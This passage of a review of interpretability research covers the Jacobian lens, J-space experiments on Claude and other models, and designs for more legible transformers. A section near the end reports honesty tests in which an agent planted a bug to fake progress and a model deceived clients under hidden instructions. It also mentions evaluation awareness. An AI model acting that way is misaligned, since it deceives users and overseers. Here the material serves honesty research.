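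The researchers then used 90 such questions to compare the J-space part with the rest. They calculated each intermediate's direction by subtracting average stream vectors, so the direction was a pattern and not a filter. The J-space part of each direction typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five | New two-step answer ranked first |
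|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the experiment behind the first column, the researchers scaled every change to the same length. A part with 6.5 per cent of a vector's variance has only about a quarter of its length, so scaling made the J-space part nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the original concept vector. The result shows that the J-space part has much more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

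### One vector in several computations

If later components share a direction for "France", as Nanda's coordination argument implies, then changing it should affect every question about France. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" direction for the "China" one in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model answered with China's. They tested 16 such functions, covering countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common where the original word had been only weakly present in the lens, so the model may have represented those concepts along other directions.

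A changed answer doesn't by itself show that later layers compute anything with the vector, since the vector might already contain the answer. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) call that case relay and contrast it with recombination, where the receiving part combines the message with its own information. They built a small language model in which one module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

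He and Wu took the first module's message from the run on the second input, inserted it into the run on the first, and asked where the football was. A receiver that ignores the message should output "room", one that relays the other input's answer should output "kitchen", and one that recombines should output "hospital". Their main models gave the recombined answer in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the transplant. Ablation and ordinary patching gave the same results for two other models that differed only in their training data, but the transplant showed that one relayed and the other recombined.

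The China swaps come fairly close to this test, because the same change produces a different answer for each question. But the vector for "China" might overlap with those for "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", so that later layers only have to select one. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this on two-step questions by swapping either the intermediate or the answer at different depths. If the intermediate's vector worked because it contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier.

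The readings also appear in the order we would expect if the model calculated in steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 ranks 21 first about 71 per cent of the way through the layers. The next intermediate, 42, ranks first about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

### Tasks that survive without the J-space

Some computations don't depend on lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, then swapped that language's lens vector for another's at the tokens of the following question. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for an author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, although "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often as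 in the other tasks.

This contrast is weaker than it first appears, because the swap left the passage unchanged. A head can attend directly to the Spanish words when the model continues them. The experiment shows that the model uses lens vectors at the question to answer questions about the language, but can continue the passage without them. The J-space at the passage may still play a role in writing Spanish.

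The researchers also returned to counting characters in a line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, but the model still broke lines in about the right place. When asked for the number of characters, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change the line breaks in the continuation task. This was expected, because the lens had shown no numbers to replace in that task. The model can therefore use a count without representing it as number words, and can convert it to number words when a question requires them.

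To test many tasks at once, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply block the next word. Even across the widest range of layers, this barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging grammaticality, picking the odd one out, or finding an answer in a given text. Scores on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on analogies, Caesar ciphers, trivia, translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Scores on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

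Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning but not automatic processing. The list of tasks also fits a simpler explanation. In every task that survived, the model can choose from a few labels or copy words from the prompt, while most that failed require words the prompt doesn't contain. Trivia questions failed too, though they often need only one step of recall. The precaution about likely next tokens doesn't protect a word the model will write three tokens later, and a lens vector is partly a direction for saying a word later. The two-step swaps are better evidence about reasoning because they change an answer in a predicted way instead of just making the model worse.

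### How much fits into the J-space

Readable content appears mainly in the middle of the network. In Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise for the first third of the layers. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, they are words for topics and intermediate results, and after that they increasingly match the next token. The early noise may mean that those layers don't represent anything in this form, or that one average derivative can't describe the long path from them to the output. Gurnee and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right.

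Researchers estimated how many lens vectors are active at once by adding vectors to the reconstruction of a stream vector until another one helped no more than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25. These vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the stream's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

One category can occupy many lens vectors, so 25 active vectors don't correspond to 25 separate ideas. After the single word "shark", the lens listed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". When the model read lists of 80 unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. With 80 words from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few, including words the model hadn't reached. When the list moved from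 animals to colours, most of the animal words disappeared after a single colour.

### Evidence of many readers

Many components should read a shared code, so Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly MLPs respond to lens vectors. They fed a unit-length direction into the next layer's MLP and divided the length of the output by the median for random directions. For lens vectors, this gain was about 1 in early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle and fell again near the end. For the directions that individual neurons write, the gain stayed near 1 throughout.

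A few neurons could produce a tenfold response, so the gain doesn't measure how many neurons read a direction. The researchers separately analyzed the weights and found that directions aligned with the J-space connect to MLP neurons more strongly and more broadly than other directions do. The gain test also presents each direction alone. In normal operation, an MLP receives it mixed with everything else in the stream, and the response may depend on the mixture.

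Attention heads can carry a lens vector to other positions. The researchers looked for heads that amplify lens vectors and preserve their identity, so that the vector for "spider" comes out closer to "spider" than to other words. They zeroed the outputs of the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that did best on both measures. At the layers most affected, 67 per cent of the lens's 25 highest-ranked tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

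The researchers also tested whether the model could report a concept they had added to the stream at the user's message. Removing the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads didn't reduce it. These heads therefore matter for moving readable content between positions, even though most next-token predictions stay the same without them.

### What the method builds in

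Researchers choose lens vectors for their effect on the output, so finding that they affect the output proves little. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a token's lens vector is the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. The 88 per cent success rate in the naming experiment is therefore mainly a check that the lens works on full-sized changes. Gurnee and colleagues also say they expected some link between the lens and the model's output because of how the lens is constructed.

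The tenfold gain has the same problem. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging derivatives favours directions that later layers amplify, and that have similar effects in different contexts and at different distances between tokens. Suppose a stream has 1,000 dimensions, and later layers multiply one of them by 10 and the rest by 1. They stretch a typical random direction by a factor of only about 1.05. But multiplying a random output direction that corresponds to no word by Jₗᵀ, as if it were a token's, produces a vector that leans towards the amplified dimension. Later layers stretch that vector by a factor of about 3.2, so it would also look privileged compared with random directions, despite being meaningless. Measuring the gain of such vectors in a real model would show how much of the tenfold figure is related to words.

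The paper's controls address other objections better than this one. To test the attention heads, the researchers rotated all the lens vectors together, which preserves the angles between them. No group of heads relayed the rotated vectors as well as the originals. This rules out that some heads copy any set of directions with the same geometry, but the rotated directions were not chosen for their effect on the output.

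SAE features are a better comparison because an SAE learns only to reconstruct the stream. The more closely a feature matched the J-space, the more strongly MLPs amplified it, and they barely amplified the least aligned half. But the researchers used the lens to sort the features, so the sorting again favours directions with large effects. The result still shows that some features the model actually has lie near the amplified directions. In the earlier middle layers, the best-matched features had a higher gain than the lens vectors, which suggests that the lens only approximates what the model uses.

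Holding the lens coordinates fixed tests whether the remainder affects the answer independently of them. In the naming experiment, the zero in the table is almost guaranteed because, near the output, the lens vector for "rugby" is nearly the same as the unembedding's direction for "rugby". If researchers prevent the stream from changing along that direction, the word's score can hardly rise.

The fall from 28 to 6 per cent on two-step questions is more informative, because the researchers held the intermediate fixed and measured a different word, the answer. But besides the intermediate's name, they also fixed the tokens in its J-space part, which could include words closely related to the answer. The result suggests that most of the remainder's effect passes through lens vectors, but the separation isn't as clean as it looks from the numbers.

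The strongest evidence against the circularity objection is that the swaps change answers in ways that follow from the word's meaning. Researchers derive the vector for "ant" from its tendency to make the model say "ant", and that doesn't guarantee that the vector will make the model give the number of an ant's legs. The objection therefore seriously weakens the gain measurements, but it weakens the two-step swaps and the swaps across several questions about one country much less.

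### Results in other models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to repeat the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They had an advance draft of the paper and fitted the lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens each. The tests on intermediate words in another language and on misspelled words replicated. Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak but positive effect. They also found groups of similar layers, but the boundaries were less distinct than in Claude.

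On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite in Claude's middle layers, so the "France" swap may have worked only because its vector resembles the one for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs related in this way. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed completely, which he says may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. He still considers the core findings replicated, but the Qwen results are better evidence that the lens finds meaningful words than that the model reasons through them.

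Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts and to give false positives. He also thinks noise does more harm in interventions than in reading. His reasons are that removing a lens vector removes only part of a concept, and that stronger steering also amplifies the errors in the vector. He recommends the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses that researchers then check by other means.

An informal test on GPT-2 was less favorable to the Jacobian lens. It used 60 prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the model's most likely next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is a poor test of what the Jacobian lens is meant to do, because a lens that correctly returns "spider" before the model outputs "eight" gets a bad score. In Claude, too, the Jacobian lens rarely matches the next token before the final layers.

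The small sample of 30 sequences used to fit the lens is probably not the main cause. Fitting it on 150 sequences made almost no difference, and Nanda notes that in Anthropic's own tests, 10 texts worked nearly as well as 1,000. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its purpose. But that test scored the lens's probabilities, which the lens isn't built to calibrate. GPT-2 may also be too small to have the structure that Anthropic found in much larger models. Neither this test nor the next-token test measured whether swapping an intermediate concept that the model doesn't output changes its answer.

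Later papers have applied the lens to more models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted it to Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images and text, and compared the geometry of the word directions across layers. The geometry differed between early and late layers even when the lens was fitted on a single prompt, and 100 prompts gave a pattern close to the one from 1,000. This agrees with Anthropic's result that the geometry changes with depth, but it doesn't show that either group of layers reasons with the vectors.

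*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for cases in which Minerva-7B does not output an answer that is present in its middle layers. The Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. In the four that only the Jacobian lens found, the true answer ranked 8th or 9th under that lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens, so the difference depended partly on a cut-off at rank 10. Intervening on the target token's direction produced 11 corrections, while intervening on a random direction or an unrelated token's direction produced none.

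Which words a person looks for can matter more than which lens they use, because looking for the wrong words can miss information that the lens makes available. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lens readings taken just before a model's response to predict whether the model would emit a particular marker. With Anthropic's readout, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531, close to chance. A measure that used the same lens with a larger vocabulary reached 0.717, though it too was near chance on one benchmark.

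### What this means for claim D

These results contradict claim D for part of the stream, and they do so more directly than a successful probe does, because the labels come from the model's own vocabulary. Someone who reads "spider" can predict that swapping in "ant" will change the model's answer to 6. When that prediction is right, the content is decodable, legible and used by the model.

A list of words is an incomplete reading because words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show how the model relates them. Barez and colleagues point out that "photo" could refer to a photograph or be the first piece of a longer word such as "photoperiodism". Gurnee and colleagues also found positions where the top tokens made no sense to them, and they don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept without a one-token name, or their own failure to recognise a concept.

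The vocabulary limits what people can read, as Nanda's group saw in Qwen, which has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences, lines of poetry and crossword clues. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, although removing them had little effect. The test used only two prompts for each kind of text, and Nanda calls it preliminary. If the finding holds, an English model might contain the same concept without a token that would reveal it.

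Variance is a poor measure of content, so the 10 per cent figure doesn't mean that only 10 per cent of the stream is legible. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that the directions the lens selects can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. If a single direction holds most of the variance in Claude's stream, as Delisle and Tan found in other models, lens vectors could explain a large share of the remaining variance and still account for less than 10 per cent of the total.

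People can also read some of what lies outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues compared SAE features with lens vectors, most features fell outside the J-space. These were mainly about syntax and bookkeeping, and such features can have clear names. The line-break code that researchers deciphered in Claude 3.5 Haiku is another example, since the lens normally shows no character count in Sonnet 4.5. Other parts of the remainder may have no simple description, and SAEs don't capture everything in the stream.

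Even for a familiar concept, it is unclear what the part of its vector outside the J-space does. For "soccer", that part holds about 93 per cent of the variance, and these experiments tested it mostly by its effect on answers. It may instead help the model predict grammar, style or related words. Researchers could test this by swapping that part between two concepts, holding the lens coordinates fixed, and measuring which predictions change across ordinary text.

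## Whether training and design can make the stream more legible

Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward legibility (claim C), so researchers can add pressure for it and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the model becomes much easier to read and still predicts about as well, ordinary streams are hard to read mainly because nothing in their training favored legibility. If it predicts much worse, compact codes and legible codes may conflict, but the cause may also be something else, such as hardware and training methods built for ordinary models.

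Some legibility appears without training or design aimed at producing it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-space already exists in a base model, which has only been pretrained. Attempts to increase legibility have changed the neurons, the stream, the weights or the training text.

### Neurons that suppress their neighbours

An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, but that write is hard to name if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to prevent this by replacing the usual activation function with

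SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x lists the inputs to a layer's neurons and the multiplication is entry by entry. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), survives almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore has a reason to give a feature its own neuron.

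Replacing the standard activation function with a softmax linear unit (SoLU) made neurons much easier to interpret, but this change alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation restored the lost performance. In blinded tests of the resulting models, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what a neuron represented for 60 per cent of neurons, compared with 35 per cent in standard models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

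The extra LayerNorm can also hide features. If a feature has the values (1, −1, 1, −1), SoLU shrinks it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and LayerNorm then restores it to (1, −1, 1, −1). A person inspecting the neurons before the LayerNorm sees only a faint pattern, but the layer writes to the stream using the restored values. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that this happens, so SoLU probably made some features clearer and others harder to find. The drop in performance without LayerNorm is therefore a better guide to how much performance is lost by giving up superposition, although part of the drop may come from less stable training.

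### Separate streams for attention and MLPs

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream into two vectors at each position. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only MLPs add to it. MLPs read the sum of the two streams, and attention heads compute their queries and keys from the same sum. But the heads compute their values, the content they move between positions, from the token stream alone.

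Separating the writes adds little legibility, because researchers can already add up the attention writes and the MLP writes of an ordinary stream separately. The restriction on values matters more. In Nanda's example, MLPs look up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", and in an ordinary transformer a later head could copy the result. In the dual-stream design, the result goes into the context stream, where it can influence which tokens a head attends to, but the head can't copy it. The model has to copy the name instead and look up the sport at the later position. Apart from normalisation, the token stream is always a weighted sum of transformed token embeddings, which makes its contents easier to trace.

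Kerce and Fox also restrict how information mixes between channels. They divide the stream into one block of coordinates per head, so a model with six heads and 516 dimensions has blocks of 86 coordinates. Dense mixing lets any coordinate affect any other, while independent mixing limits each coordinate's effect to its own block. Kronecker mixing uses a single number for each pair of heads to set how strongly one block affects another. For example, if two blocks contain (1, 2) and (3, 4), adding the second to the first with a weight of 0.5 gives (2.5, 4). Six heads need only 36 of these numbers, few enough for a person to inspect, whereas a dense map needs 266,256.

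The models had up to 29 million parameters and were trained on school material. The loss was 2.42 with dense mixing, 2.48 with Kronecker mixing in attention, 2.50 with independent mixing in attention, and 2.62 with independent mixing in the MLPs as well. Kerce and Fox present the increases over dense mixing, of 2.5 to 7.9 per cent, as increases over a standard transformer, but their dense model already had two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5 per cent. If the two increases add up, the recommended Kronecker design raises the loss by about 0.15 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 14 per cent.

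It is less clear how much this improves legibility. Deleting the token stream raised the loss by 36 per cent and deleting the context stream raised it by 9.5 per cent, but we would expect deleting the token stream to have a larger effect because it contains the embeddings and everything attention has moved. Heads did become more specialised. In the model with independent attention, one head attended most strongly to the word a pronoun refers to in 48.3 per cent of samples, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for heads in the dense model. That makes the head's function easier to guess, but doesn't show that people can tell what either stream contains.

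Kerce and Fox describe an optional addition that comes closer to rewarding legibility, though they didn't use it in their main experiments. It applies the unembedding to the stream after every layer and scores the result against the next token. This might suppress useful intermediate words. In the question about the legs of an animal that spins webs, for example, it would reward a middle layer for "eight" and not for "spider".

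### Models with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between components by setting all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero after each training step. They kept fewer entries as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

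When most of a transformer's weights are forced to be zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream. The stream can also no longer be rotated without consequences, because a write of (10, 0) needs one nonzero weight but its rotated copy (6, 8) needs two. Training therefore favors putting a concept on a single coordinate, a pressure that is absent in an ordinary transformer.

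To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when they froze everything else at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, which are the nonzero weights between its parts. Circuits in the weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

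The circuit for closing strings has only nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quote and writes to one coordinate of the stream. Another writes a positive value to a second coordinate for a double quote and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first coordinate to find the quote and copies the second coordinate's value to the end of the string. A person can name these two coordinates without training a probe to find a direction.

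Understanding a circuit for nested lists let the researchers predict a new failure. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a coordinate that represents depth. Longer text dilutes this average. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them give 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The researchers predicted that the model would therefore close a long nested list as if it were flat. It did, even with the whole network intact, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, because the prediction could have failed. But the researchers hand-picked three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to study.

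The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Some of this inefficiency comes from problems other than the demand for legibility, since many neurons stop responding during training and current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights poorly.

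Comparisons within the sparse models come closer to isolating how much performance is lost to legibility. At a fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. When the researchers widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, circuits became smaller and predictions improved. This fits the explanation that features share directions because the stream has limited width. If so, legible codes need a wider stream, and rewarding legibility in training wouldn't remove that need.

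Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with maps between its stream and that of an ordinary dense model. They changed the sparse model's coordinate for quote type and mapped the change into the dense stream, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that a person can sometimes use a legible model to work out what a less legible one stores.

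### What a smaller circuit leaves out

A model with few weights will tend to have circuits with few edges, whether or not its computation is simpler. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found this after removing 70 or 90 per cent of a trained image classifier's weights. The circuits for individual image classes then had about three or nine times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits, which used 15 per cent of all nodes. This doesn't refute the OpenAI result, because Zhang removed weights after training while OpenAI limited them during training, but some of the 16-fold difference may come from measuring circuit size in edges.

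Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, measured circuit size by counting nodes and found smaller circuits in weight-sparse models than in the dense model on two of three language tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did better than the dense one. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned such a rule. The corresponding circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes.

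Another test used sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun should match the first. The names in the examples used to find circuits always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those sentences, so it must have been doing something else. Drori's search set the rest of the network to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. This objection applies to the search method and doesn't show that weight-sparse training fails to make models more legible.

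Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single MLP weights instead of circuits. They removed a weight, collected the texts where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short program describing when the weight matters. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010 and, according to the program, the weight matters after quotation marks. If restoring it only there leaves the loss 0.002 above its original value, the description recovers 80 per cent of the effect. A description passed if restoring the weight only where it applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and the result held up on new text.

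In the OpenAI model, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights tested passed, as did 9.6 per cent in a sparse model of Drori's trained on short stories. The rate was 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70M. The gap is large, but the test suits sparse models. In a dense model, a single weight connects a neuron to one arbitrary coordinate of the stream, so it may be meaningless even when the neuron's whole write direction is easy to name. A program can also pass by listing dozens of tokens without showing what they have in common.

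### Training what the model would say if interrupted

Counterfactual reflection training does not change the architecture. It relies on the idea that middle layers reason with words the model might say later. If they do, training a model to say certain things when interrupted should put related words into its J-space even when it isn't interrupted.

Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and interrupted each attempt at a random turn. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The same model wrote the answers while its prompt contained 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of values for Claude. The researchers then removed the principles from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the answers alone. Attention connects the answer to the unfinished task, so the gradient from the answer also reaches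 the weights that write to the stream during the task.

Neither test asked the model to reflect. In one, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, and the model had to summarise its progress. In the other, the model played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks to raise fees. A language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for such words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

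| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the words undid most of the improvement and didn't affect the original model. The second result is weaker than it looks, because removing them also made the original model more deceptive. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the selected words. The training text may also have made the model more honest in general, regardless of the preceding task. Fine-tuning another model on the same answers after unrelated tasks would help separate these explanations.

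The method changes what the stream stores without changing the format of the whole stream. The Jacobian lens could already read such words before the training, and the parts it can't read remain unchanged. Ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, has a similar effect. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" partway through the message in the post-trained model, but "pain" and "now" in the base model. Nobody had rewarded the model for making that assessment readable. However, training directly against a readout may make the readout less informative.

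### Testing legibility with people

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. People's own sense of understanding isn't a safe substitute, as an experiment with image models shows. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed 377 participants' responses to SAE features from six models. Participants saw images that activate a feature, then either clicked where it would appear in a new image or described it in words. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but those features scored lowest on the clicking task.

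In the same study, a model trained on labelled images scored 86 on the clicking task, where 50 is chance, while four newer general-purpose models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. But across the six models, interpretability didn't correlate with performance on other tasks. This counts against the idea that more capable models must be harder to read, though six image models are a small sample and provide little evidence about language models.

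*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises tests that show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most, since a description can fit these and fail on inputs that activate it less. Asking people to predict activity on new text is a harder test. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts did this from written descriptions of features in a medical search model, and their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the features came from the 60 with the highest automatic interpretability scores, so the result doesn't apply to typical features.

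With automatic scoring, researchers can test many more features. In *C²R* (2026), a study of SAEs, GPT-5-mini agreed with three human annotators on 97.3 per cent of individual predictions, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. A language model may therefore be good enough to compare large groups of features but still misjudge particular ones.

Researchers could test weight-sparse models more directly by having one group of people study a sparse model and another group study a dense model that predicts text equally well. Both groups would get the same amount of time, and the researchers would then count how often each group correctly predicts a new failure, such as the one on long nested lists.
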